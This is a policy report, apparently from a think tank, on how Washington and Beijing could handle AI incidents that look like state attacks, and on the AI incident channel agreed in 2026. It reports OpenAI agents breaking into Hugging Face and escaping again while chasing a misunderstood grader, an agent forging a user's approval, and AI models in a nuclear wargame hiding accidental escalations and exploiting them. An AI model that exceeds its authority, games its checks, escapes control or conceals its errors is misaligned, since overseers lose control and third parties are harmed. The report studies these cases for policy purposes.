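| 192 | An alert reaches OpenAI's security staff | Nothing new | Nothing new; OpenAI would know its agents had misbehaved on its own network |
| 216 | OpenAI finds the credentials and calls the victim | Nothing new, unless someone calls | OpenAI's suspicion, if the company reports it |
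| 240 | OpenAI admits responsibility | An American company says nobody ordered it | The same claim, with little time to check it |

For several days, Beijing could have evidence naming OpenAI and no innocent explanation for it. Chinese analysts would soon recall that OpenAI put former NSA head Paul Nakasone on its board in 2024 and won a Pentagon contract worth up to $200 million in 2025. They would then learn that the company had been testing a model's ability to hack.

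In the real investigation, Hugging Face announced the breach, and the two companies could compare stolen credentials over the course of a day. A Chinese security agency would be unlikely to publicise the loss or discuss its passwords with an American company. But an angry accusation from Beijing might make Washington order every AI developer to search its records, which could expose the agents sooner than OpenAI's own alert did. American officials would probably first ask the NSA and the military, which would truthfully deny involvement, so this would work only if the officials also thought to ask the companies.

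Beijing's slow hotline procedure would not matter in this case, since Beijing would be the one calling. Washington could answer within a minute and still have nothing useful to say for nine days. A flat denial at hour 72 would be true of the government but would look like a lie by hour 240. American officials would do better to say that no agency had ordered the intrusion and that they were now asking private companies about it.

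Washington could not safely promise that the intrusion was over, either. OpenAI believed it had fixed the problem in early July, according to Axios' *OpenAI says its AI agents breached its own systems before Hugging Face* (2026), but was proved wrong within two days. If the White House had passed that assurance to Beijing, it would have become false without anyone in Washington knowing. After the admission, staff reported on 23 July that they had shut down all work with the family of models mainly responsible, then found another version and shut it down on 29 July. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (2026) recommends automatic circuit-breakers for accidental losses of control and graduated escalation for adversarial ones. A foreign victim has no access to the circuit-breaker and may not be able to tell which kind of incident it faces.

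In a calm month, Beijing would probably treat the theft as espionage and respond with a protest and perhaps a hack of its own. The same ten days would be far more dangerous during a confrontation over Taiwan.

### How often AI systems escape control

The most widely quoted count of AI loss-of-control incidents comes from the Loss of Control Observatory, run by the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, with funding from the UK government's AI Security Institute. OECD's *Record Surge in AI Loss of Control Incidents Raises Safety Concerns* (2026) puts the Observatory's July total at over 300, nearly double June's. The count covers systems that escaped a user's control, lied, ignored instructions or acted harmfully. This definition is wide, and most of the incidents would not interest a foreign ministry. Huxiu's *中美AI具体谈了什么？* (2026), a Chinese commentary, gives examples such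 as an agent that forged a user's message to fake the user's approval.

*Scheming in the wild* (Shaffer Shane, Mylius and Hobbs, 2026) explains why the centre collects such cases. It defines scheming as the covert pursuit of misaligned goals, and argues that laboratory tests may produce behaviour that never occurs in ordinary use. Real-world reports avoid this problem, but they are incomplete. According to Eastern Eye (2026), the observatory relies on people posting about incidents on X, and software developers posted most of this year's cases. The observatory expects its figures to be too low, because someone has to notice the behaviour, think it important and write about it publicly. The figures would miss an agent inside a secret network, because incidents there are not posted publicly.

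The trend is also less clear than the headlines suggest. Huxiu reports 1,664 incidents up to 9 August, including 306 in July, up 93.67% from June. That implies about 158 in June and 1,200 in the rest of the period. If those 1,200 all occurred in 2026 and the observatory counted them in the same way, the other months averaged well over 200 each, so June was unusually quiet and part of July's surge was a return to normal. News of the Hugging Face intrusion may also have prompted more people to post. Since people are using more agents, a rising total does not show that each agent is becoming less reliable.

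Huxiu also cites Stanford University's count of 362 AI incidents in 2025, up from 233 the year before. Stanford draws its count from a database of press reports of harm, including harm from deepfakes and faulty driverless cars, so its total and the observatory's measure different things.

A count of incidents would be more useful to Washington and Beijing if it separated them by their consequences. *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025) proposes ranking incidents by severity (how many people they affect and how badly) and persistence (how hard they are to interrupt). Deleted files would rank low on both. The Hugging Face agents would rank fairly low on severity but higher on persistence, since they got out again after OpenAI thought it had stopped them. In a crisis between governments, whether the incident crossed a border or reached a state network would also matter.

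### When a machine's act counts as the state's

The legal rules on state responsibility come mainly from articles that the UN's International Law Commission completed in 2001. Courts and governments treat most of these articles as binding custom, although they are not a treaty. A state is responsible for the acts of its own organs, such as an army or a ministry, even when they exceed their instructions. It is not normally responsible for the acts of a private company unless it directed or controlled what the company did, gave the company governmental powers, or later adopted the act as its own.

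Control is hard to prove. In 1986 the International Court of Justice found that the United States had trained, armed and financed the contra rebels in Nicaragua. The court still declined to hold the United States responsible for the rebels' abuses, because Nicaragua had not shown that the United States controlled the operations in which they occurred.

By this standard, the July intrusion was not an act of the US government. OpenAI ran the test for its own purposes, and a Pentagon contract would not change that conclusion unless the Pentagon had directed the test. The law does not treat software as an actor, so lawyers ask who was using it.

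A government would find it harder to deny responsibility for an agent run by its own laboratory. Scientific American describes tests at Britain's AI Security Institute in which staff deliberately gave agents internet access and some agents went beyond their instructions. The institute had no purpose-built system for monitoring the tests live. If one of those agents had damaged a Chinese network, Britain could not have blamed a private company. Lawyers could argue about whether the rule on state organs that exceed their instructions, which was written with people in mind, also covers those organs' software. But the articles on state responsibility do not make intent a general condition of responsibility, so a lack of harmful intent would not by itself clear Britain.

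A duty of due diligence could make a state responsible for failing to prevent harm it did not cause. In 1946 two British warships struck mines in Albanian waters, and Britain could not prove who had laid them. The International Court of Justice still held Albania responsible in 1949. It found that Albania must have known about the mines and had failed to warn the ships. It reasoned that no state may knowingly let others use its territory to violate another state's rights.

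How far this applies to computer networks is in dispute. Since 2015, Washington and Beijing have endorsed a voluntary UN norm that states should not knowingly allow wrongful cyber acts from their territory. The United States said in 2021 that it had not found enough state practice to show a general binding duty. Experts who expanded on the norm that year said governments are not expected to monitor everything on their networks.

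Whether the government had a reason to act therefore depends on when it knew. OpenAI staff saw warning signs in May, but a company's knowledge does not automatically count as the state's. By 16 July the FBI knew of an attack, apparently without knowing whose agents were responsible. In the hypothetical case, a call from Beijing with a server address would give Washington the knowledge it lacked, and therefore a reason to act under the law, or at least under the norm. This is a good reason to call even when the caller expects a denial.

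If Washington were not responsible, Beijing could not lawfully take countermeasures against it for the intrusion itself. Beijing might still disable the American server and plead necessity, if disabling it were the only way to protect an essential interest from grave and imminent danger. The shutdown would look like an unprovoked Chinese attack to an American defender who did not know about the agents.

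### Would a rogue system give itself away?

Some people might expect a system with no orders to behave so aimlessly that a competent investigator would soon see no government was behind it. The July agents did leave some odd evidence. The only customer content they opened at Hugging Face was five datasets that seemed connected with hacking tests. They also got in each other's way, and some refused to take part.

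But they also moved through the network much as professional hackers do, and OpenAI compared their behaviour with coordinated attacks by traditional threat actors. Hugging Face's first statement describes a patient campaign in several stages and distinguishes the real damage from "decoy activity". Hugging Face inferred the motive in a reconstruction published after OpenAI had explained the test.

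The agents were pursuing a goal that made sense only inside the test. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that most of them already had the correct answer but kept attacking because they wrongly believed the marking system would also check how they had found it. In Scientific American, Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the safety organisation Apollo Research, accepts the word "rogue" for behaviour that went far beyond what OpenAI intended, rather than for a model developing malicious goals of its own.

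An agent pursuing the wrong goal can therefore look like a spy. In the hypothetical case, it would copy information about software flaws from a Chinese state database, which an American intelligence agency would also want. Investigators might notice that it ignored more valuable secrets nearby, and this would be worth telling their leaders. But it would be weak evidence against espionage, because a careful spy also takes only what he came for, and a government that knew investigators looked for such oversights could easily fake them.

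### "The AI did it"

The opposite worry is that governments will learn to blame their AI systems for attacks they ordered themselves. Something similar has already happened in the argument over OpenAI, where Timnit Gebru, an AI researcher quoted by Combs, complained that talk of rogue models had drawn attention away from what the company itself had done.

A government's claim that a rogue AI system acted without orders becomes less believable as more guilty governments make it. Suppose, with invented numbers, that officials put the chance of an ordered attack at 60% before the other government blames a rogue system. If guilty governments make this claim a tenth as often as innocent ones, the estimate drops to 13%. If they make it eight-tenths as often, the estimate drops only to 55%, and the next government that tells the truth will have trouble being believed.

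A victim can compare the accused side's logs with its own, and a close match would show whose system did it, but logs would be less useful for showing whether anyone ordered it. A guilty government could hand over the true record of its attack, changing only the instruction at the start. It could also have an AI write pages of plausible reasoning about cheating on a test, to make it look as if the system had acted without orders. Records that an outside body had held since before the incident would be much harder to fake.

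OpenAI brought in two independent research groups, METR and Redwood Research, which published a 91-page analysis on 26 August. It came out more than six weeks after the break-in, and OpenAI had asked the groups to examine only 7 to 13 July, according to Fortune (2026). The analysis is good evidence for anyone who trusts American researchers, but Beijing might not trust them.

A government's actions after an incident may be more convincing than its denials. OpenAI stopped all training and use of the model mainly responsible. Schneier asked why prosecutors had not charged the company, and compared the case to the Morris worm of 1988, a graduate student's experiment that spread across the early internet and led to his criminal conviction. Prosecuting OpenAI would be awkward because intent would be difficult to prove, but it would give a foreign victim more evidence than another denial, much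 as India's dismissal of three officers did after its missile landed in Pakistan.

Governments have dealt with a similar excuse before by making intent largely irrelevant. Under a 1972 convention that both the United States and China have joined, a state that launches a space object must pay for the damage it does on the ground, even if nobody was at fault or a private company owned the object. After a Soviet satellite scattered radioactive debris over northern Canada in 1978, Moscow paid three million Canadian dollars, and Canada did not have to prove negligence. No such treaty covers AI. If one did, a government that blamed its AI would still owe the money. A government that had ordered an attack would therefore have less to gain by lying, and one that had not could admit that the system was its own without first having to convince others that it meant no harm.

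## How people and AI models respond to ambiguous incidents

A government that wrongly suspects an attack does little harm if it only sends a protest, so the danger of misattribution depends on what leaders do about their suspicions. Researchers have tried to measure this by putting soldiers, students, members of the public and, more recently, AI models into invented crises. The people mostly showed restraint, unlike most of the AI models.

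### Losing a drone and losing a crew

In October 2015 Turkey shot down a Russian drone that had strayed into its airspace, and Moscow publicly ignored the loss. A month later Turkey shot down a crewed Russian jet, and Russia bombed Turkish-backed rebels and supply convoys in Syria. The incidents also differed in other ways, so comparing them can't show how much the crew mattered. *Wargame of Drones* (Lin-Greenberg 2022) tested this with an imaginary incident, varying only the type of aircraft.

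In one experiment, 28 people with US military experience were randomly assigned to seven teams. Each team acted as planning staff for an American commander and had 30 minutes to propose a response after a fictional country, Katunia, shot down a US reconnaissance aircraft over an ally's territory. Four teams read that the aircraft was an unarmed Predator drone. The other three read that it was a crewed plane and that all four people aboard had died.

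None of the drone teams proposed military strikes, but all three of the other teams did. The drone teams preferred protests, threats of sanctions, fighter escorts for later flights or a show of force. One drone team agreed that "We are not going to war over a Predator." On a team that had lost a crew, an army colonel said, "The gloves are off." The three teams that proposed strikes still chose limited targets and tried to avoid a wider war.

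Seven games is a small sample, but the result is hard to attribute to chance. If the type of aircraft had made no difference, the chance that the three teams proposing strikes would be exactly the three that had lost a crew is 1 in 35. Lin-Greenberg also surveyed 158 US officers, who chose from five responses ranging from no action to a limited airstrike. On average, they chose milder responses to the loss of a drone than to the loss of a crewed aircraft, even when the pilot had survived.

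The game's main weakness as evidence about ambiguous incidents is that the players knew who had fired and that it was deliberate. They held back because they had lost only a machine, not because they doubted the cause. The drone was also the target, whereas a government whose sailors died in a collision with an unmanned boat would be in the position of the three teams that wanted strikes.

In another wargame, Lin-Greenberg found that restraint after a drone loss may also encourage people to shoot at drones. *The Remote Revolution*, Boston University's account of a talk on his later book, reports that he expects drones to make confrontations more frequent but generally less intense. In Dizikes (2025), *How drones are altering contemporary warfare*, he says many uses of drones have not led to the escalation people predicted. More frequent confrontations would still give governments more chances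 to misread one.

*Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines* (2020), from the American research institute RAND, describes a wargame set in a future with many autonomous weapons. The players faced a crisis in East Asia that involved China, the United States and American allies. They sometimes switched their systems to autonomous mode to show resolve. In one case, systems in that mode used force in a situation nobody had anticipated, although the humans had not intended to fight. This was a single game with no comparison group, and the people who run such a game largely decide how its machines behave, so it shows that this kind of escalation is conceivable but not how likely it is. The players' use of autonomy as a signal is perhaps more worrying, because it suggests that leaders might give up human control when a mistake would do most harm.

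### Cyberattacks and fear for nuclear command

People also seem more restrained after cyberattacks than after conventional ones. In survey experiments published in 2019, Sarah Kreps and Jacquelyn Schneider had Americans read about attacks by different means, including cyber, conventional and nuclear weapons. Respondents were less willing to support retaliation with force after a cyberattack, even when the damage was comparable. Kreps and Schneider called this a firebreak, a gap that stops a conflict in one domain from spreading to another. However, the respondents were members of the public, and they were asked about attacks, not about incidents that could have been either attacks or malfunctions.

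*Frankly, the United States is under attack* (2018), an article on the political science blog The Monkey Cage, describes cyber crisis games and a survey of 800 people recruited online. About 52% of respondents chose to de-escalate, 30% chose minor diplomatic or economic escalation, and 18% chose more escalatory offensive options. In the games, players who took Beijing's role tended to wait, gather intelligence and lobby diplomatically. This is encouraging, but the players did not have to deal with the Central Military Commission afterwards, as a Chinese leader would.

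Marcelo Leal and Paul Musgrave asked Americans how their government should respond to cyberattacks that did different kinds of harm. The World's *Ladder Theory Part II* (2022) reports that respondents chose harsher retaliation as the harm increased, and the most drastic when many people died. The public does not choose the response, but a president who wants to wait for computer logs would find waiting harder after a hospital network had failed and patients had died.

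In the largest of these wargames, reported in *Hacking Nuclear Stability* (Schneider, Schechter and Shaffer, 2023), 580 players handled a crisis between nuclear powers. The researchers varied whether a team had a cyber weapon that could disable its rival's nuclear command, the most dangerous target in these wargames, and whether its own command was vulnerable to hacking. One might have expected a team that feared losing control of its weapons to use them first.

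Schneider and colleagues found that players who feared for their own command systems did not immediately rush to use nuclear weapons. Players who had a cyber weapon were more dangerous, because their confidence in it encouraged more aggressive attacks on the rival's nuclear forces. Vulnerable teams were also more inclined to automate their nuclear command or let lower-ranking officers launch, which would protect a country's ability to retaliate but make an accidental launch more likely.

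These findings are evidence against the simplest fear, that an unexplained intrusion into China's early-warning network would quickly lead to a nuclear launch. But the players knew that no real missiles could arrive while they talked, and they learned of their vulnerability from a briefing. Officers who found an intruder in a live warning system would not know how much of the information on their screens was still accurate.

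### What deniability and denials do

In most of these studies, participants knew who had attacked them. *Implausible Deniability and Escalation in the Gray Zone* (Sukin and Hedgecock, 2026) examined attacks designed to let a government deny involvement. Its survey experiments on cadets at the US Military Academy varied whether the attack was cyber or conventional, and whether a state or a proxy group carried it out. Cadets were more likely to escalate in response to a deniable attack, but they chose less intense responses.

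The two results fit together because escalation is measured relative to the initial attack. If cadets answer a minor cyberattack with sanctions and an airstrike with a similar airstrike, only the sanctions count as escalation, even though the retaliatory airstrike does far more damage. Sukin and Hedgecock explain that states have more room to escalate from a low level because the next step has less serious consequences for them. This suggests that misattribution would lead to many small overreactions and few large ones. However, deniable and ordinary attacks start from different levels, so the definition of escalation may account for part of the higher rate. The participants were also cadets, not the officers who would advise a president.

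*Responding to uncertainty*, an earlier paper by the same two authors, used a survey experiment on the public to argue that covertness affects support for retaliation more than the type of weapon does. It separates how certain officials are about the attacker from how long they take to name one. This distinction is useful for AI-enabled incidents, in which a government may identify a server within hours but need weeks to find out whether anyone gave an order.

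A denial can also calm people who don't believe it. *Denying the Obvious* found that Americans were significantly less supportive of escalation when another country denied an attack it had obviously carried out than when it admitted the attack. The first of the three experiments had 954 respondents, according to the *Appendix to Denying the Obvious*. An earlier experiment by Pischedda and Cheon found no significant difference, so the effect may depend on the scenario or the wording.

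The earlier odds calculation treats a denial only as evidence of innocence, and a routine denial is very weak evidence. But if *Denying the Obvious* is right, a denial can also let the victim's leaders hold back without looking weak. An official who says "our AI malfunctioned" may therefore help end a crisis even if the other side privately doubts the claim.

None of these experiments told participants that an AI system had acted without orders, so the closest evidence is indirect. Leal and Musgrave found more support for retaliating against a state or a terrorist organisation than against unaffiliated individuals, which suggests that people would also want less retaliation if they accepted that no government was behind an AI's act. In 2025 Schwartz and Horowitz surveyed British members of parliament and the public about a hypothetical Russian invasion of Estonia, and found that a nuclear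 threat was more credible when an automated system would carry it out. People apparently accept that a machine might carry out a threat that leaders would hesitate to carry out. They might also believe that an AI could act without orders, but the experiment concerned deliberate threats and does not show this.

### The record of cyber incidents

Governments have behaved much like the people in the experiments. Brandon Valeriano and Ryan Maness counted 110 cyber incidents between rival states from 2001 to 2011, and found that only 20 of 126 pairs of rivals had used cyber operations against each other. *The Escalation Inversion and Other Oddities of Situational Cyber Stability* (2020), by Jason Healey and Robert Jervis, who also wrote on misperception, makes the optimists' strongest point, that no state had ever responded to another's cyberattack with military force, even after NotPetya and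 the winter attacks on Ukraine's power grid.

A partial exception came in May 2019, when Israel bombed a building in Gaza that it said Hamas hackers were using. But the two sides were already exchanging fire, and Hamas is not a state.

The Atlantic Council's *What do we know about cyber escalation* (2019) concludes that cyber operations have tended to give great powers a way out of a crisis, because leaders can send a signal without using their armed forces. When Iran shot down an American drone in June 2019, the United States responded with a cyberattack after Trump had called off an airstrike. Sukin and Hedgecock cite research finding that Gulf governments tried to save face and calm the situation after public cyber intrusions, even when they were confident who was responsible.

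A run of calm outcomes is weaker evidence of low risk than it appears. If each serious cyber incident had a 1% chance of leading to military force, the probability of 110 in a row passing without it would be 0.99¹¹⁰, or about 33%, so the record fits that risk reasonably well. At that risk, another 110 incidents would have a 67% chance of producing at least one military response. This calculation treats incidents as alike and independent, which they are not. But if AI allows more people to carry out serious intrusions, even a very low risk per incident could add up quickly.

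In most past incidents, governments also had weeks to investigate, few people died, and there was usually no military crisis at the time. Healey and Jervis argue that the optimists and the pessimists may both be right, but about different situations. Cyber operations can release pressure in calmer periods, but the same operation could set off a war during an acute crisis, when each side expects the other to strike. Because the record comes mainly from calm periods, it provides little evidence of what would happen during a blockade of Taiwan.

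A larger incident might also affect systems that past incidents did not. *Cyber Warfare & Inadvertent Escalation* (Acton, 2020) describes how a state could wrongly conclude that its nuclear forces were under attack. It might mistake espionage for sabotage, find malware that had spread by accident from a conventional system, or blame its opponent for a third party's operation. An AI agent could cause any of these situations, and the last two would require no hostile intent from the government blamed.

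Kempkey, Boddy and Ge-Wang (2026), in *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk*, make a similar point about the Cold War, when no proxy conflict grew into a war between the great powers. They attribute this partly to communication between the two sides and to having hours to make decisions. This is a historical judgement, not a measurement, but it suggests that the record is reassuring only if both conditions still hold. Neither would hold in an AI-enabled incident that develops in minutes, since Beijing takes up to 48 hours to answer a call.

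### AI models in a simulated nuclear crisis

Officers and analysts may also ask an AI model what an incident means, as the analyst did in the 2026 ship episode. The model's advice can influence human decisions, even though nobody is proposing that language models should decide whether to launch nuclear weapons.

In 2024 Rivera and colleagues found that several models tended to escalate in simplified conflicts. Lamparth and colleagues gave the same fictional US–China crisis to models and to 214 national security experts. The two groups broadly agreed on many choices, but the models could be more aggressive, and small changes to the scenario affected the models' answers. Developers have since replaced all of the models in both studies several times.

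By 2025 the models differed more clearly. Kenneth Payne, of King's College London, and Alloui-Cros collected nearly 32,000 decisions from a repeated game in which each player can cooperate or betray the other. Google's Gemini exploited cooperative opponents, OpenAI's models kept cooperating even when it hurt their results, and Anthropic's Claude adapted. A game with two choices is a very simplified model of a crisis, so Payne built a more detailed one.

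In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of two fictional nuclear powers, loosely based on the United States and the Soviet Union around 1960. One state had more warheads and better technology, and the other had a much larger army. Each pair of models played six games, and each model played one game against a copy of itself, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns. The seven scenarios included a test of alliances, a race for minerals and a feared first strike. Twelve games had a fixed deadline of 12 to 20 turns.

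On each turn, a model assessed the situation and predicted its rival's next move. It then announced an intention and privately chose an action, which did not have to match the announcement. Both sides moved at the same time. They chose from 30 options, ranging from complete surrender to a nuclear attack on cities, which were described to them in words without numbers. The side that acted more aggressively usually gained territory, and a large enough lead won the game.

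Payne also built in accidents. When a model chose an action at or above the level of nuclear signalling, the program sometimes replaced it with one that was one to three steps more extreme. The chance was 5%, 10% or 15%, depending on whether the model had rated the risk of miscalculation as low, medium or high. Only the model whose action had changed was told that this was an accident. It could tell its rival in a public statement, and its instructions suggested that it consider this.

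Accidents happened in 18 of the 21 games, on 46 turns in all. No model told its rival that a move had been unintended, and the rivals read the accidents as deliberate. After one of Claude's accidents, GPT-5.2 wrote that its opponent had "a consistent escalation bias". Some models tried to exploit the confusion, and Gemini planned to secure territory by using the impression its own accident had made.

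The accidents also caused two of the three full-scale nuclear attacks in the tournament. GPT-5.2 had chosen a final nuclear warning in one game and, in another, several tactical strikes that it described as "strictly limited to military targets". The program raised both choices to the maximum. Gemini chose the third attack deliberately.

The models were aggressive even without accidents. At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons in 95% of the games. After a nuclear-level action, the rival de-escalated only 25% of the time. No model chose any of the eight concession options, even when it was losing.

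GPT-5.2 lost all four of its games against other models when there was no deadline, but won six of eight when there was one, mostly by escalating far more. The games with deadlines also used different scenarios, some of which threatened the state's survival, so Payne cannot fully separate the effect of time pressure from that of the stakes. Still, the result suggests that a model's behavior in a relaxed exercise may not predict its behavior in an emergency.

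### How much the tournament shows

Payne calls the misreading of accidents a fundamental attribution error, the tendency to explain what others do by their character rather than their circumstances. But assuming intent may have been reasonable. Claude went beyond its announced intention in 70% of its middle-level actions. If 10% of all its middle-level actions were accidents, a rival that assumed every overshoot was intentional would have been right about six times in seven.

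The silence of the side that knew about the accident is harder to defend. It left the rival without another explanation for what looked like a deliberate act, much as India's silence did after its missile landed in Pakistan. No model ever admitted to the accident, though an admission might not have convinced a rival that had seen many bluffs.

The rules may explain part of this behaviour. A model won by gaining territory, so a reputation for recklessness could be useful, and an admission brought no certain reward. Real leaders also want to survive, and a state that gained territory through a nuclear exchange would still lose its cities. Twenty-one games are too few for precise estimates, no human players faced the same scenarios for comparison, and developers have since replaced the three models. A model that plays a ruthless leader when told to compete might give more cautious advice to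 an officer who asks what an unexplained radar track could mean. The tournament is good evidence that models can withhold an innocent explanation in a crisis, but only weak evidence of how often a model acting as an adviser would recommend retaliation.

### Why the results disagree

The human studies and the tournament put their participants in very different positions.

| Test | What participants did not know | What was at stake | Usual response |
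|---|---|---|---|
| Drone shot down | How the attacker would react | One machine | Protest or show of force |
| Crewed aircraft shot down | How the attacker would react | Four deaths and US credibility | Limited strikes |
| Threat to nuclear command | Whether their weapons would work | Nuclear deterrence | No rush to strike first |
| Deniable attack, cadets | How far the sponsor would admit its role | Mostly limited harm | More frequent but milder escalation |
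| AI tournament | Whether a rival's jump was an accident | Territory or national survival | Further escalation |

Jervis's theory of misperception predicts that leaders will see more hostility and planning than there is, while most of the human experiments measure what people do after they have decided who attacked them. This difference between belief and response explains much of the apparent conflict. Both can be right, since Washington could wrongly conclude that Beijing had ordered an attack on a port and still limit itself to sanctions. People's threshold for retaliating with force seems to be a very high probability when an incident breaks a machine and a much lower one when it kills someone.

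A mild response to a mistaken belief can still do harm, though. Officials who wrongly blame Beijing for one incident will be quicker to suspect it of hostility in the next, and Chinese officials will remember the undeserved sanctions. Several such errors could turn a calm year into the kind of crisis for which there is the least evidence on how people respond.

The human evidence should count for more than the tournament when a single incident kills nobody and happens in a calm period, because the experiments and the historical record are consistent. It is a poor guide to an incident that kills people, threatens nuclear command or happens during a confrontation over Taiwan. The tournament was closer to those conditions, but its players were AI models in a game that rewarded aggression.

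A better test would combine the two. Experienced officials from both countries could face the same damaging incident. Some would be told that an AI had acted without orders, some would hear a plain denial, and some would hear nothing. The researchers could vary the number of deaths, the time allowed and whether a crisis was already under way. Half the teams could have an AI adviser. Existing Track 2 groups could run this game without waiting for either government to agree on a new channel.

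## The AI incident channel agreed in 2026 and what it would need

By early December 2026, the United States and China had described the purpose of their planned AI incident channel in general terms but had not said publicly who would answer it or which incidents would justify a message.

### From Geneva to Washington

The two governments held their first formal talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024. The White House National Security Council and the State Department led the American side and treated the talks as a specialised way to manage risk, according to Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit*. Beijing saw them more as one pillar of a stable relationship, as it had once seen climate talks.

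That November, Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that humans should keep control over decisions to use nuclear weapons. According to AsiaOne, Lora Saalman of the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute has called this an important point of convergence, even though both countries show signs of putting more AI into nuclear-related systems. The agreement gave neither side a way to check the other's compliance, and it did not cover an AI system that breaks into a nuclear command network or misreads a radar.

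The talks then lapsed until May 2026, when Trump visited Beijing and agreed with Xi that their governments would discuss AI again (Xinhua, *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI*, 2026). Scott Bessent, the US Treasury secretary, wanted the talks to keep non-state actors from getting powerful models. On 20 September he met Chinese officials in Manhattan and proposed an alert system for AI incidents. *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported the next day that Beijing had not yet said whether it accepted. The proposal left out American export controls on AI chips, which would have been much harder to agree on.

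CNN revealed the planned boarding of a Chinese ship two days before the Manhattan meeting. Neither government has connected the two events, and a Chinese scholar had published a proposal for an AI hotline before CNN's story appeared.

### Two texts and several dangers

The White House released the American version of the agreement late on 25 September in a fact sheet, *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026). Beijing published its own version the next day. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), an article on the site ChinaTechNews, quotes both. Washington wrote that the two countries had "established" a dialogue on "Super Intelligence (SI)", Trump's preferred name for AI, and that the next exchange would take place "by November 2026". The Chinese text, also carried by the state news agency Xinhua, refers to AI and puts the next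 exchange "in November 2026". In almost identical wording, both governments agreed to establish "a bilateral communication channel" for SI incidents (in the American text) or AI incidents (in the Chinese text).

*U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that the White House said the two sides had agreed to call the technology "super intelligence", but Beijing kept the ordinary term. The difference probably matters little unless someone reads "super intelligence" literally and decides that a faulty chatbot or drone does not qualify. Caixin, a Chinese news outlet, used *shijian* for "incident" in its headline. The word is usefully broad because it can describe a deliberate act as well as an accident, while the narrower *shigu* refers to accidents.

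A more serious gap is that officials have described different dangers. Bessent spoke in May about non-state actors. In September, according to the Chinese-language newspaper Sing Tao Daily, he named out-of-control agents as one of the main risks and described the planned line as an emergency hotline. That month, Xi told Trump that they could work together to guard against the misuse or malicious use of AI. Misuse usually means that someone deliberately uses a model to do harm, which is a different problem from an agent escaping from a laboratory. Berkowitz noted that it was unclear which incidents would be serious enough for the channel, or what the two sides would tell each other.

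Bessent gave the fullest official description in New York on 10 November, reported in The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). He said the two sides had agreed on a direct channel to alert each other to serious incidents, and that the dialogue should "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems". He also expected them to exchange good practice on testing advanced models before release. A week later, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* added that, in Bessent's account, each side should be able to send prompt warnings about serious incidents involving its own models. Each side would therefore use the channel mainly to disclose its own incidents, whereas the unanswered calls to Beijing were mostly American attempts to ask or explain something during a crisis.

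### What Trump and Xi agreed in Shenzhen

After Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November, Bessent announced a further understanding about military AI. The details come from his CNBC interview the next day, and AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) quotes more than one version of the promise. He first said that humans should be involved in "any military decisions that SI makes", then that AI should not be autonomous in "major military actions", and later that no major military operation should begin without a human.

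A rule about any military decision would cover a ship's automatic defences and a program that disables a foreign server in response to a hack, while a rule about major operations might cover neither. No version of the rule would have prohibited the planned boarding of the Chinese ship.

In Beijing's shorter account, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), Xi calls for more communication to guard against AI's safety risks and keep AI always under human control. It does not mention military decisions or the incident channel. This does not contradict Bessent, but it leaves American officials without a Chinese statement to cite if the PLA automates something alarming. Udinmwen wrote on 28 November 2026, in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, that neither side had explained how the understanding would work.

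As of early December, neither government appears to have announced that the channel is working, or reported a separate November session of the AI dialogue. Trump and Xi expect to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami, where they could at least name the offices at each end of the channel.

### Hypothetical: an American agent in a Chinese power company

A hypothetical incident shows what those offices would have to do. It is 2 a.m. on a Saturday in Washington, and the PLA is exercising near Taiwan. Engineers at an American AI lab discover that an agent left its test environment six hours ago and entered the network of a power company in southern China. They cut off the agent's access at 2:11. They do not know whether it changed any settings or whether the power company has noticed the intrusion.

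The lab has already done better than OpenAI did in July, when it took more than a week after the break-in at Hugging Face to discover the agents responsible. A sender cannot warn of an incident it has not noticed, so spending on monitoring at AI labs may improve this channel more than spending on the line itself.

The engineers next have to tell their government, and it is not obvious whom to call. California's law on advanced AI, SB 53, gives developers 15 days to report a critical safety incident to the state's emergency services office, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger. China gives most network operators four hours to report a serious cybersecurity incident, although its rules mainly concern incidents on an operator's own network. A US–China channel would need faster reporting than either American deadline requires, through a federal desk that is staffed at night and accepts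 reports of a few lines.

The lab's lawyers may still want to wait before reporting an incident. Gomez, Harré and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-testing AI incident escalation*, point out that developers are usually the only ones who can see the early signs of an incident, and have the least incentive to report them. Aviation has a similar problem, and near misses there are investigated under international rules without assigning blame. Doing the same for AI would conflict with the suggestion that prosecuting a lab could help persuade a foreign victim that nobody had ordered the attack. One compromise would be to protect a lab from punishment for what it reports quickly, but punish it for delay or concealment.

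### Which incidents deserve an alert?

At 2:40 the lab reaches the duty officer, who has to decide whether the incident is serious enough to tell Beijing about. Gomez and colleagues built and tested rules for the similar decision of whether an AI incident needs an international response.

An assessor applies the procedure's eight criteria in order. The first two are whether AI was a cause and whether existing rules exclude the whole field, as they often exclude military uses. Some events then trigger escalation even before any harm is known: help with chemical, biological or nuclear weapons, the theft of a model's weights (the numbers that make it work), or a developer's loss of control over its AI. Otherwise, the assessor checks whether the incident is part of a pattern, how severe the harm is, whether it is spreading across borders and whether it can be reversed. The last criterion covers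 near misses. The assessor then escalates the incident, sends a lesser alert or discards it.

Gomez and colleagues applied these criteria to ten cases. The right-hand column below is this report's own application of their results to a US–China channel.

| Test case | Result | Use for a US–China channel |
|---|---|---|
| State-sponsored spying with Claude | Escalate | The government receiving the alert may be the attacker |
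| Mass production of sexual deepfakes | Escalate | Grave, but unlikely to look like an attack by a state |
| Exposed database on a platform for AI agents | Alert | Useful if intruders could use the exposed keys abroad |
| Psychological harm from chatbots | Escalate | A matter for regulators |
| Coding agent that publicly targeted a programmer | Alert | Nobody had identified who ran the agent |
| Alleged plot to use ricin, a poison | Discard | AI's role unconfirmed |
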